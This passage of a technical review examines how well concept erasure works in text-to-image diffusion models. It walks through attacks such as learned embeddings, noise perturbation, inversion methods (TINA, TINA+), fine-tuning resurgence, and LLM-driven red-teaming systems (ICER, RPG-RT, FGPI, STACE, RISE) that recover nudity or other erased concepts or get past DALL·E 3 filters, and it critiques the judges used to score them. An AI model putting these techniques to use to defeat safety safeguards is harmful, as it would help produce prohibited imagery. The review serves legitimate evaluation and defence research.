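| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

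The seven methods are within five percentage points of one another when the prompt names the erased concept, but up to 70 points apart when it uses an embedding learned by textual inversion. The results for UCE, both versions of ESD and RECE are consistent with avoidance, while those for gradient ascent look much more like removal.

RECE's results show why testing erasure with a single attack isn't enough. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE and gradient ascent appear about equally thorough, at 7.2 and 6.5 per cent. But a learned embedding brings the concept back in 58.2 per cent of RECE's images, compared with 0.6 per cent of gradient ascent's.

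The gradient ascent result also helps address the objection that textual inversion may teach a model the concept instead of recalling it. Lu and colleagues used 100 pictures and 3,000 updates in their search, more than Pham and colleagues had used, and still couldn't recover the concept from the gradient ascent model. Because the search doesn't work on every model, UCE's 71.2 per cent looks more like recall. But gradient ascent also damaged the model's other abilities, and a damaged model may be hard to teach. Learning an embedding for an unrelated object on the same model would show whether the failure is specific to the erased concept.

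General damage can't explain the whole result. In another test, the original model drew the concepts recognisably in 78 per cent of images. After gradient ascent, the figure was 52.2 per cent for unrelated concepts and below 1 per cent for the erased one. If gradient ascent had weakened everything equally, we would expect those two figures to be similar.

The three methods that best resist a learned embedding also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues see this as a trade-off, which is plausible, but they report each method at only one strength, and the strength matters a lot. They ran gradient ascent for 60 updates on most concepts and only 10 on two of them, because longer runs tend to ruin the model. Testing each method at several strengths would show whether some offer a better trade-off than others.

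### Supplying part of the picture

In inpainting, the user blanks out part of a picture and the model fills it in. Lu and colleagues blanked out the centre of pictures showing the erased concept. In another test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps for generating a picture, and the erased model ran the rest. The CLIP column below shows how closely the filled-in centre matches the concept's name, and the other columns show recognition rates in per cent.

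| Method | Inpainting, whole picture | Inpainting, CLIP score of the centre | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.7 | 29.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| UCE | 69.1 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| Task vectors | 66.8 | 25.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
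| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 24.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The inpainting recognition rates are nearly useless as evidence that the models remember erased concepts. The blanked-out square was 225 pixels wide in a picture 512 pixels wide, so it covered only 19 per cent of the area, and the classifier classified the whole picture. A church with its centre blanked out usually still has a visible roof and steeple. Running the classifier on pictures with a plain grey square in the centre would give the right baseline. If it recognised 60 per cent of those, gradient ascent's 61.7 per cent would be almost no evidence that the model remembered the concept.

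The CLIP scores are a better measure because they cover only the part the model drew. They separate the methods more clearly, and ESD-u does well on them despite its high recognition rate. Lu and colleagues also point to a recognisable *Starry Night* completed by the task-vector model, which had resisted a learned embedding. This is suggestive, but the model could have continued the swirls by copying the visible brushwork around the hole, even if Van Gogh's style had been erased from it.

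A stronger test is to have the model finish an image that the original model began before the concept was erased. After erasure with STEREO, the model never produced the concept when prompted by name, but it did so in 21.2 per cent of images when the original model had run the first 10 steps. With RECE, the figure was 36.5 per cent after only 5 steps.

The half-made picture already contains information about the concept. The broad layout forms early, so after 10 steps there may be a steeple-shaped blur against the sky. But models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors received the same kind of half-made pictures and rarely finished them as the concept, so when the concept does appear, the model that finished the picture must have contributed to it.

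That contribution might still be quite general. A model trained without any images of churches, but able to draw towers and windows, might turn the blur into a passable church. STEREO's rise from 3.2 per cent after 5 steps to 21.2 per cent after 10 could reflect a faint trace of the concept left in the model, or just a clearer blur. The technique is pointless as an attack, because anyone who can run the original model for 10 steps can run it for the other 40.

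### Disturbing the noise

Lu and colleagues also tried to dislodge the erased model from its usual path by adding random noise after every denoising step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\,\varepsilon_D)+\eta\,\varepsilon$$

Here αε_D is the ordinary denoising step, ε is fresh noise, and η sets how much of it to add. If an edit has only steered denoising away from churches, the added noise might move the image back to a point from which the model would generate a church. The method needs no training and no picture of a church.

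With added noise, the figure for ESD-u in the first table rises from 1.0 to 27.7 per cent, but repeated tries could account for much of the effect. For each prompt, the researchers made 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If ESD-u had an independent 1 per cent chance of drawing the concept each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21 per cent. The same calculation for UCE gives 66 per cent, far more than the measured 21.9 per cent. These estimates are rough, because the 24 images aren't really independent and strong noise spoils some of them. A tester could check the effect of repeated tries by giving the ordinary sampler 24 different seeds and selecting the best image in the same way.

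A comparison between samplers supports the same conclusion. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, the concept appeared in 16.9 per cent of UCE's images, 20.4 per cent of ESD-x's and 13.0 per cent of ESD-u's. Adding more noise than this therefore raised UCE's rate by only 5 percentage points. A rate measured by name also seems to depend heavily on the sampler, which is another reason to be careful when comparing figures from different papers.

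Lu and colleagues argue mathematically that adding noise gives a model a nonzero probability of generating the erased concept. Their argument assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, so it can't establish that they do, and the probability may be far too small to matter. More usefully, they show individual cases where adding noise led a model to generate an image of a church after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed with that model.

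Their last test tracked the concept as the edit got stronger. At each strength, they generated 25 images per concept and measured how far the average CLIP embedding had moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength, and the images settled on a consistent substitute. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the images remained varied, much like images made without a prompt. These results fit the distinction between removal and avoidance. But an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute, as UCE would if the developer redirected "church" to "building", so this test alone can't classify a method.

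### Finding the starting noise

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* tests whether any plausible starting noise would make the erased model generate a particular picture of the erased concept. Diffusion inversion can find a candidate noise by running the sampler backwards from the picture's finished latent. Generating forwards from that noise then shows how closely the model reproduces the picture.

The researchers did this for six concepts and nine erasure methods, but they didn't test every method on every concept. The average reproduction was good, scoring at least 25 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy. The inversion could use the pictures' captions, so the erased models reproduced churches even when given text that described them.

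A good reproduction would mean little if it needed a bizarre starting point. A normal starting latent consists of D = 16,384 independent random numbers, and the researchers scored each recovered latent z_T by its negative log-likelihood:

$$-\log p(z_T)=\frac D2\log(2\pi)+\frac{\lVert z_T\rVert^2}{2}$$

Only the last term varies, so the score depends only on the length of the vector. For ordinary random noise, the score is about 23,250 and rarely differs from that by more than 200. A vector of zeros has the lowest score, about 15,060, but makes a poor picture because the model never trained on noise like that. The test therefore looks for scores close to those of ordinary noise instead of the lowest ones.

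To judge how close is close enough, the researchers compared pictures of the erased concept (E) with photographs of other things (R):

$$d=\frac{\text{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\text{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)}$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match another, and 𝒩 stands for the scores of ordinary noise. When d is 1, the erased concept is as close to ordinary noise as the photographs are. In the paper's invented example of successful erasure, d is 43.02. The highest value in the real experiments was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and some values were below 1.

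The two sets of pictures differ in source as well as concept. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection, while the concept pictures are generated by Stable Diffusion. This difference could affect d even if nothing had been erased. The original model, tested in the same way on the same pictures, is the more convincing control, and many of the erased models scored about the same as it did.

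As a further control, the researchers cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model from which churches had been erased. The reproduction was poor, at 15 decibels, and the score of the starting noise was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Inversion therefore can't reproduce every picture equally well. But a scrambled picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a coherent picture of an object the model had never learned would be a fairer test of whether success requires knowledge of the concept.

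The paper also reports that searches begun from ten unrelated photographs found ten different starting latents that all led to roughly the same picture. Their average cosine distance was 0.58 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for a tench, compared with close to 1 for unrelated random latents. The researchers suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable because so many latents can produce the same picture.

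Even if a starting latent has a normal length, it is one of an enormous number of possible latents, so a user who draws random seeds has practically no chance of hitting it and generating a church by accident. The result shows that the model can still generate churches, but has little bearing on how likely they are to appear in ordinary use.

### What an untrained network can reproduce

*TINA* removes the text altogether. It inverts a picture with an empty prompt, then generates from the recovered noise with an empty prompt too. Ordinary inversion is inaccurate under these conditions, because each step backwards needs a noise prediction for a latent that it hasn't found yet, and uses the previous latent's prediction instead. TINA starts from that approximation and adjusts the latent until it satisfies the exact relation

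$$z_t=C_1(t)\,z_{t-1}+C_2(t)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed by the noise schedule and ∅ is the empty prompt. It makes 25 adjustments at each of the 50 steps.

Against STEREO, TINA recovered the tench in 72 per cent of cases, while P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion recovered it in 2 per cent at most. TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 44 per cent of cases. The paper treats such a reconstruction as definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists.

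Inversion followed by generation can reproduce an image of a church even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose the network predicts zero noise for every input. Inversion then just multiplies the latent by C₁ at each step. If these factors shrink an entry of 1.0 to 0.07 by the end, generation undoes them and returns it to 1.0. The church comes back perfectly because the starting "noise" was a faint copy of it.

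The researchers found this problem themselves. In August 2026, the extended version of *TINA* introduced a successor, TINA+, and tested both methods on an untrained U-Net with random weights. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a classifier recognised the concept in that network's output.

| Inversion without text | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48 | 86 |
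| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, starting from a noised picture | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA's success rate for Van Gogh was 44 per cent on STEREO, lower than its 60 per cent on a network that had never been trained on paintings. Its earlier success rates therefore can't show that a model has retained a concept. The failures may be more informative. STEREO's unsuccessful reconstructions kept the paintings' composition but lost the brushwork, so the edit seems to have changed how the model renders the style.

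TINA+ guards against faint copies by checking the length of the latent throughout the inversion. If ᾱ_t is the share of the original signal left at step t, ordinary noising gives an average squared length of

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

The expected squared length of the latent, m_t, approaches D = 16,384 as the picture turns into noise. On the untrained network, the squared length fell instead. TINA+ penalises a latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below m_t, and it skips the first tenth of the inversion by starting from a slightly noised picture. The likelihood score in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* also depends only on length. The intact church's starting noise had a nearly normal score, so that reproduction did not come from a faint copy of the picture.

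With this safeguard, TINA+ still recovered most of the erased concepts. The figures are success rates in per cent, with UnlearnDiffAtk for comparison.

| Erased concept and method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Church, ESD | 66 | 90 |
| Church, AdvUnlearn | 8 | 92 |
| Church, STEREO | 10 | 78 |
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 32 | 60 |
| Van Gogh's style, STEREO | 0 | 46 |
| Taylor Swift's face, STEREO | 0 | 94 |

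It also recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 attempts after the researchers had used ESD to erase them from a version of PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

These figures are much better evidence than TINA's, but an untrained network is a weak control because it can't denoise anything, whereas an erased model still draws buildings, landscapes and faces. Here too, the important comparison would be with a generator trained without churches. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, so a competent model can often reproduce pictures it never trained on. The input could also supply far more of the concept than in Concept Inversion, since the starting noise holds 262,144 bits at 16 bits per number, 21 times as much as a learned embedding.

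One later result shows that a working generator can fail the test. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, pair each picture of the concept with an edited version that lacks it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic rendering of the same scene. They add noise to the original picture's latent, z_src, and train the model to predict

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

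where z_ref is the edited picture's latent, and α_t and σ_t set the amounts of picture and noise in z_t. Removing this "noise" leaves the edited picture. The training uses both the original prompt and an empty one, so it also affects generation without text.

For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded in 76 per cent of cases on the original model and in none on the model treated with VisualErase. The treated model's image quality on unrelated prompts stayed close to the original's. This strengthens the case that TINA+ detects something specific to the concept, because it failed on a model that could still draw well.

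It's less clear that VisualErase removes the concept. The same team developed TINA+, and VisualErase trains the empty-prompt predictions that TINA+ depends on. A model trained to turn partly generated Van Goghs into photographs may still be avoiding the concept, but in response to visual features instead of words. Xiang and colleagues' description of their method as redirecting the path to the concept fits that interpretation. An attack optimised against VisualErase would be a better test than TINA+, which the team had in mind when they designed the defence.

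### Changing the weights again

None of these tests change the erased model's weights. Someone who has downloaded the model can change them, and there are two rather different ways further training might make it generate churches again.

Deliberately training an erased model on pictures of churches will almost certainly restore its ability to generate them, whether or not the erasure left anything behind. The speed of learning may be more informative. If the erased model needs far fewer pictures or updates than a comparable model never trained on churches, it probably kept much of what it had learned. The comparison would need to use the same learning rate and pictures for both models, and should count updates until a classifier recognises churches in images generated from new prompts.

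Further training can also restore an erased concept by accident. A user trains the model on something harmless, perhaps photographs of their dog, and finds that it can generate a church again. This is called concept resurgence. It would be a serious weakness in a model released with public weights, because people routinely adapt such models and could undo the safeguard without meaning to.

Erasure edits can be quite small, which gives some reason to expect that further training could undo them. Lu and colleagues used 200 updates for ESD and at most 60 for gradient ascent, and a user's own training may well run longer. Ordinary training reduces the error on the new pictures, and its loss does not reward the model for keeping the edit. Methods that rely on avoidance look especially vulnerable, since they change only the route from the word to the concept. But training on pictures of a dog,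 for example, might leave that route untouched, so experiments are needed to show how often the concept returns.

To test whether further training restores an erased concept, a developer could adapt the erased model to several harmless subjects and prompt it with the erased name after every few hundred updates. Adapting the original model in the same way would show how much the new training changes its general ability to draw churches. A model could fail this test even if it resisted every learned embedding and every starting noise in this section, because those searches leave the model's weights unchanged.

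## Prompts written by language models, and how their success is judged

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell tend to find garbled prompts that few real users would type, and a filter for unnatural text could block many of them. Language models can write test prompts that read like normal requests. *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chin, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of prompt by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language. Prompts from its language model averaged about 820, while those from the three older attacks averaged between 10,580 and 69,880.

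Most attacks that use a language model run the same loop. The language model writes a prompt, the generator returns a picture or a refusal, and a judge scores the result. The score guides the next prompt. Because the attack is black-box, it can be used on a hosted service as well as on an erased model.

In an early version, *FLIRT* (2023), the language model imitates a few example prompts, and the results determine which examples it sees next. Later judges give more detailed feedback. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the judge rates the prompt and the picture separately, giving each a safe or unsafe label, a score from −1 to 1, a category and a written reason. The highest-scoring unsafe prompts so far help guide the next prompt.

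The judge affects the result twice, because it steers the search and then counts the successes. If it mistakes town halls for churches, the search will favor prompts that produce town halls, and the attack success rate will rise even though the erasure is working.

### What the attacking model learns

ICER, the method of Chin and colleagues, learns by collecting prompts that have worked, without changing the language model's weights. For each new test, it shows the language model three of these prompts as examples. Each collected prompt has a success total α and a failure total β, which both start at 1. To choose the three, ICER draws a random number for each prompt from a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β), and takes the prompts with the highest numbers.

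Suppose one entry has contributed to six successes and two complete failures. Its totals are 7 and 3, so its mean is 0.7. The number drawn for a new entry, with totals of 1 and 1, will be higher than the number drawn for this one 30 per cent of the time. ICER therefore uses mostly proven examples but continues to test new ones.

The collection mattered more than this selection rule. ICER succeeded against ESD on 48.71 per cent of the nudity prompts that the safeguarded models had blocked, and still on 43.35 per cent when it picked entries from the collection at random. The length of the search also mattered. With only one pass through the prompts, the success rate was 15.24 per cent with three fixed examples and 24.25 per cent with a growing collection.

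ICER counts a success only if the new prompt's picture also resembles the original prompt's picture. Chin and colleagues also applied this check to the older attacks, and it changed which attack looked strongest. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded in bringing back nudity.

| Attack | ESD, any picture | ESD, similar picture | AdvUnlearn, any picture | AdvUnlearn, similar picture |
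|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 51.59 | 33.05 | 11.80 | 3.22 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 37.98 | 16.95 | 10.52 | 4.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.95 | 11.58 | 14.74 | 2.11 |
| ICER | 68.22 | 48.71 | 42.81 | 17.60 |

Against ESD, Ring-A-Bell is the strongest attack without the check and the weakest with it. A developer who has erased nudity wants none of it in any picture, so the success rate without the check is the relevant one. The rate with the check is closer to what an attacker who wants a particular picture could achieve.

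Ring-A-Bell's 98.95 per cent is also much higher than the 35.79 per cent that the original Ring-A-Bell paper reported for ESD, using one image per prompt. Chin and colleagues combined three versions of each prompt and made three images from each version, which gave nine chances to succeed. If each image independently had a 35.79 per cent chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed 98 per cent of the time, so the number of tries could explain the difference.

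*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RPG-RT, a method that changes the language model itself. RPG-RT writes 30 variations of each prompt, sends them to the target, compares the results in pairs, and trains the language model to favour the better prompt in each pair.

The rules for these comparisons can be illustrated with a church. A prompt that produces a church beats one that produces some other picture, and it also beats one that the service refuses. RPG-RT doesn't rank refusals below harmless pictures, because a refusal suggests that the prompt was at least asking for the right thing. If two prompts both produce churches, the better one has the higher value of

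$$\text{score}=f(x)+2\,s(x)$$

where f measures how strongly picture x shows the concept and s measures how closely the rest of the picture matches what the original prompt would have produced. A picture with f = 0.9 and s = 0.5 scores 1.9. One with f = 0.6 and s = 0.8 scores 2.2 and wins, although its church is less distinct.

RPG-RT learns f from pairs of pictures, one with the concept (x⁺) and one without it (x⁻). Part of its training minimises

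$$-\log\sigma\big(f(x^{+})-f(x^{-})\big)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when both pictures get the same score and 0.13 when the picture with the concept scores 2 points higher. A detector decides which picture goes on which side (NudeNet does this for nudity), so f can learn the detector's mistakes.

Cao and colleagues reported an attack success rate for nudity of 62.91 per cent on ESD and 40.35 per cent on AdvUnlearn, where none of the six other attacks exceeded 2 per cent. ICER also did far better than the older attacks on AdvUnlearn. This suggests a defence trained on optimised prompts may not protect against requests in natural language, although both teams used NudeNet to judge success.

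Once trained against a target, RPG-RT's language model can rewrite a new prompt without further search. On 94 unseen prompts, its ASR was 69.50 per cent against a strong setting of SLD. Ring-A-Bell reached 69.15 per cent in the same test but had to run a new search for every prompt.

Before testing FGPI, the method in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on more than 6,000 example conversations covering seven types of attack. The model takes a prompt and the resulting picture as input, then generates an explanation of what to change and a rewritten prompt. The researchers reported a success rate of over 90 per cent within five rounds.

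| Attack | What it learns | Feedback it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| ICER | A growing collection of successful prompts | A picture for every attempt |
| RPG-RT | New weights for a language model, trained separately for each target | Pictures and refusals |
| FGPI | New weights for a vision-language model, trained in advance | Pictures, with the judge's verdict on them |

ICER suits an erased model, which always produces some picture. Chin and colleagues say they would have to change ICER's scoring for a commercial service that returns an error message instead. RPG-RT can use such messages, but it needs many queries before it learns anything.

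### Agents that design their own tests

ICER, RPG-RT and FGPI test a model by rewriting prompts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the broader task of deciding how to test an erased model and then running the test. Its system, STACE, divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

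The user supplies the erased model and a request, such as checking whether it can still draw a bird. One agent turns the request into a precise specification. Another searches a library of research papers, which a language model has condensed into structured summaries. A third agent uses these summaries to propose a hypothesis, meaning a way of testing the model that might bring the bird back, and a criterion for success. A critic then comments on whether the idea is new, workable and detailed enough, and the proposer revises it. The critique and revision run for two rounds by default.

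A coding agent then writes a program to run the test, adapting published code where it can and repairing the program if it crashes. The program produces ten pictures. NudeNet checks them for nudity, and a vision-language model checks for everything else. The vision-language model's detections count only if their confidence is 80 per cent or more. A summary of the result goes into the next round. After ten rounds, STACE compiles a report for a human reader.

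STACE can run any test it can program, so it isn't limited to prompts. In Xue and colleagues' experiment on an ESD model with "bird" erased, testing the first hypothesis brought back realistic birds, and testing the second brought back birds that looked like textbook illustrations.

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten concepts in four categories. Xue and colleagues erased each concept with 200 rounds of ESD training, then used STACE and five other testing methods to generate 100 images each. The table gives the average percentage of images in which the judge found the concept.

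| Testing method | Three objects | Three painters' styles | Two characters | Nudity and violence | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly for prompts | 38.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Related expressions from a language model | 86.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| Tests of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues | 84.0 | 32.0 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
| JailFuzzer, a multi-agent prompt search | 76.0 | 22.7 | 3.0 | 60.5 | 42.3 |
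| Ring-A-Bell | 86.0 | 30.0 | 1.5 | 69.0 | 48.9 |
| STACE | 77.3 | 51.7 | 18.5 | 43.5 | 51.1 |

Xue and colleagues say that STACE found 4.3 per cent more failures than the strongest alternative, but this doesn't match their figures. They give Ring-A-Bell an average of 45.9 per cent, which would put STACE 5.2 percentage points ahead. But Ring-A-Bell's results for the ten individual concepts average 48.9 per cent, which reduces the lead to 2.2 points.

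Ten concepts are too few to make any of these leads convincing. STACE beat Ring-A-Bell by 34 points on Van Gogh's style and lost to it by 34 points on violence. Its results also vary between runs. On a model with Picasso's style erased, 40 per cent of its hypotheses succeeded in one experiment and 10 per cent in another with the same default settings. There is stronger evidence that STACE did best on styles and characters, where most of the other methods found little, and did worse than simpler methods on objects.

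The comparison of erasure methods measures success per hypothesis, not per image. A hypothesis succeeds if the judge finds the concept in at least one of its ten images. The table gives the percentage of hypotheses that succeed, averaged over the ten concepts.

| Erasure method | Hypotheses that succeeded | Hypotheses that STACE managed to run |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, 100 rounds of training | 69 | 84 |
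| ESD, 200 rounds | 68 | 92 |
| ESD, 500 rounds | 39 | 71 |
| SPM | 68 | 96 |
| EAP | 59 | 99 |
| UCE | 57 | 100 |
| SalUn | 50 | 94 |
| MACE | 34 | 73 |

MACE appears to be the most reliable of the six methods, but part of its advantage comes from test programs that failed to run. STACE ran only 73 per cent of its tests on MACE. Among the tests that ran, about 47 per cent succeeded on MACE, compared with 57 per cent on UCE and 55 per cent on the longest ESD training. These corrected rates are rough, because in four of the 80 combinations of concept and method, Xue and colleagues report more successful hypotheses than hypotheses that ran, which should be impossible.

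The success criterion is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly found the concept in 2 per cent of images, a hypothesis with ten images would have an 18 per cent chance of succeeding by accident. Such errors matter most when the success rate is low, such as the 20 per cent for Mickey Mouse on the 200-round ESD model.

Xue and colleagues say that STACE found a failure in every case except Superman on MACE, but their detailed results show that it also found none for Superman or Mickey Mouse on UCE. When they moved to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and erased the concepts with ESD, STACE's success rate fell from 68 to 32.5 per cent. They suggest that erasure was more thorough on SDXL. STACE's library of research might also have been more useful for the older model.

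The debate between the agents may add little. The success rate was 63 per cent without a critic, 68 per cent after two rounds of criticism and 62 per cent after three, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Xue and colleagues measured novelty as 1 minus the similarity between a hypothesis and the closest paper summary. The average with two rounds was 0.517, compared with less than 0.4 for a near-paraphrase and more than 0.9 for an unrelated topic, so STACE's ideas were mostly variations on published ones.

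Xue and colleagues estimate that STACE costs $0.081 per round, or $0.81 for a full test of one concept. In one experiment, 42 per cent of hypotheses succeeded, at an average cost of $0.192 per success. With a smaller set of language models, the average cost fell to $0.118 and the success rate to 38 per cent. A larger set raised the average cost to $0.487 without finding more failures. At these prices, a developer could run STACE many times, which would also help with its inconsistent results.

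### How accurate the judges are

All these rates depend on automatic judges. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, an AI security company, checked how well such judges agree with people. Most of their tests are on commercial image generators.

Members of the research team, working with little written guidance, labelled about 1,300 generated images as having no violation or a weak one, as borderline, or as having an explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. The labellers' agreement on nudity was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four other categories, kappa was only 0.24 to 0.38.

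The team then compared the labels with the judges' decisions. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags. The first two columns of numbers below are the team's results for nudity on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The other two apply those results to a hypothetical set of images containing 100 real violations.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Real violations caught | Images flagged |
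|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | .67 | .08 | 8 | 12 |
| CLIP-NSFW | .25 | .11 | 11 | 44 |
| Q16-CLIP | .27 | .57 | 57 | 211 |
| InternVL2 | .35 | .79 | 79 | 226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .67 | .70 | 70 | 104 |

The last column is the number of real violations caught divided by the precision. NudeNet catches 8 of the 100, so it flags 8 ÷ 0.67, or about 12 images. InternVL2, a vision-language model, catches 79 and flags about 226. If there were 1,000 images in total, the attack's true ASR would be 10 per cent, but it would be measured as 1.2 per cent with NudeNet and 22.6 per cent with InternVL2.

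Gemini's estimate is close to the true rate partly because its errors nearly cancel out, since it misses 30 violations and wrongly flags 34 other images. It also had an advantage over the other judges, because the team wrote detailed criteria for it and revised them after reviewing its mistakes in trial runs.

The example is only illustrative, because the 189 DALL·E 3 images weren't a random sample. The team chose images from several ranges of Gemini's scores, with extra images from the top range. Precision depends on how common real violations are, so it would differ in another set. The sample also contained only 53 violations, so NudeNet's recall of .08 amounts to about four images.

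A judge that flags too much can make a useless attack look successful. If π is the true share of violations, R is the judge's recall and F is the share of acceptable images that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{reported ASR}=R\,\pi+F\,(1-\pi)$$

When an attack never works, π is 0 and the reported ASR equals F. In the DALL·E 3 sample, InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the 136 acceptable images, or 57 per cent. This rate would probably be lower for an ordinary set of images, because this sample included many that were close to violations.

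NudeNet's low recall makes ASRs too low when it is used only to count successes, but not necessarily when it also guides the search. An attack that trains on NudeNet's decisions can learn to produce the few kinds of harmless picture that NudeNet mistakes for nudity, so NudeNet's precision may be far worse on the attack's pictures than on a general sample.

It is unclear how far this casts doubt on the results for erased models, because the published comparison of judges covers only commercial services. NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, which has weaker safeguards, with a precision of .88 and a recall of .55. Erased versions of Stable Diffusion might produce similarly obvious images, but someone would need to label a sample to find out. This check would be especially useful for RPG-RT's 62.91 per cent on ESD, because NudeNet guided that attack's training.

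Newer vision-language models are not necessarily better judges. On a set of 582 labelled images, GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found only 30 per cent of the violations at the team's threshold. Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from .70 to .95 but cut its recall from .84 to .39. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash was unreliable outside nudity. Its precision there was .49 for DALL·E 3, so about half of the images it flagged were not explicit violations.

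### Testing the earlier attacks again

FGPI's developers reported an ASR of 85.71 per cent on DALL·E 3, and RPG-RT's reported 31.33 per cent. The RPG-RT figure comes from only ten prompts with 30 images each, so it corresponds to 94 successes in 300 images.

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three attacks with their original style of judge, then scored the same outputs with Gemini. Besides FGPI and RPG-RT, they included Curiosity, an earlier method that rewards a prompt-writing model for variety. They tested Curiosity and FGPI on FLUX.2, a local generator, with OpenAI's moderation software as a filter.

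| Attack and target | Success by the original style of judge | Success by the Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, local generator | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| FGPI, local generator | 55 of 75 prompts | 5 of 75 prompts |
| RPG-RT, DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts | 3 of 990 images |

FGPI's success rate falls from 73.3 per cent under the first judge to 6.7 per cent under the second, and the comparison is fair because both rates count the same prompts. For RPG-RT, the first rate, 52 per cent, is a share of prompts, but the second, 0.3 per cent, is a share of images. The three successful images came from between one and three prompts, so the rate per prompt falls to between 3 and 9 per cent. That is still a large drop, but much smaller than a fall to 0.3 per cent.

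Gemini's mistakes are unlikely to explain these drops. It misses about three in ten violations on DALL·E 3, so RPG-RT may have produced four or five real ones instead of three.

These results don't directly refute the original claims. Xu and colleagues say that FGPI's code and data are available, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable. They wrote their own version from the published description and didn't run it on DALL·E 3, so the 85.71 per cent figure remains untested on that model. For RPG-RT they had the developers' code, and on SLD they got 75 per cent, close to the published 77. But the ten prompts for DALL·E 3 weren't public, so they substituted 33 others. OpenAI may also have changed the service since the first test.

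Three other attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of prompts against local models, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero whether the original judges or people assessed the images, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result; the attacks failed against the service's defences.

A better judge also improved the attacks when the team used it for training. On the local generator, Curiosity's success rate rose from 0 to 13.0 per cent of images, and FGPI's from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT's success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. But when the team made the local generator's filter much stricter, the trained versions of Curiosity and FGPI never succeeded.

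Training directly against the strict filter didn't help, because the attack learns from its successes and had almost none to start from. Data collection for FGPI produced 51 successful images in 1,444 attempts with the permissive filter, but only 3 in 1,550 with the strict one.

### Searching when successes are rare

RISE, the team's own attack, is designed for this situation. It uses a language model that refuses few requests, and it searches for general written instructions on how to compose prompts instead of improving one prompt at a time. Each set of instructions produces many prompts, and the set's score is the average score of its best three prompts. A few successes can therefore guide the search even if most of the prompts fail. In a second stage, RISE stops changing the instructions and uses its remaining attempts on the five best sets. White Circle has withheld the instructions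 and the resulting prompts.

On the local generator, searching over instructions succeeded on 3.67 per cent of prompts, whereas the same search over individual prompts succeeded on 0.9 per cent. This supports the idea behind RISE, but only weakly, because each search was run once.

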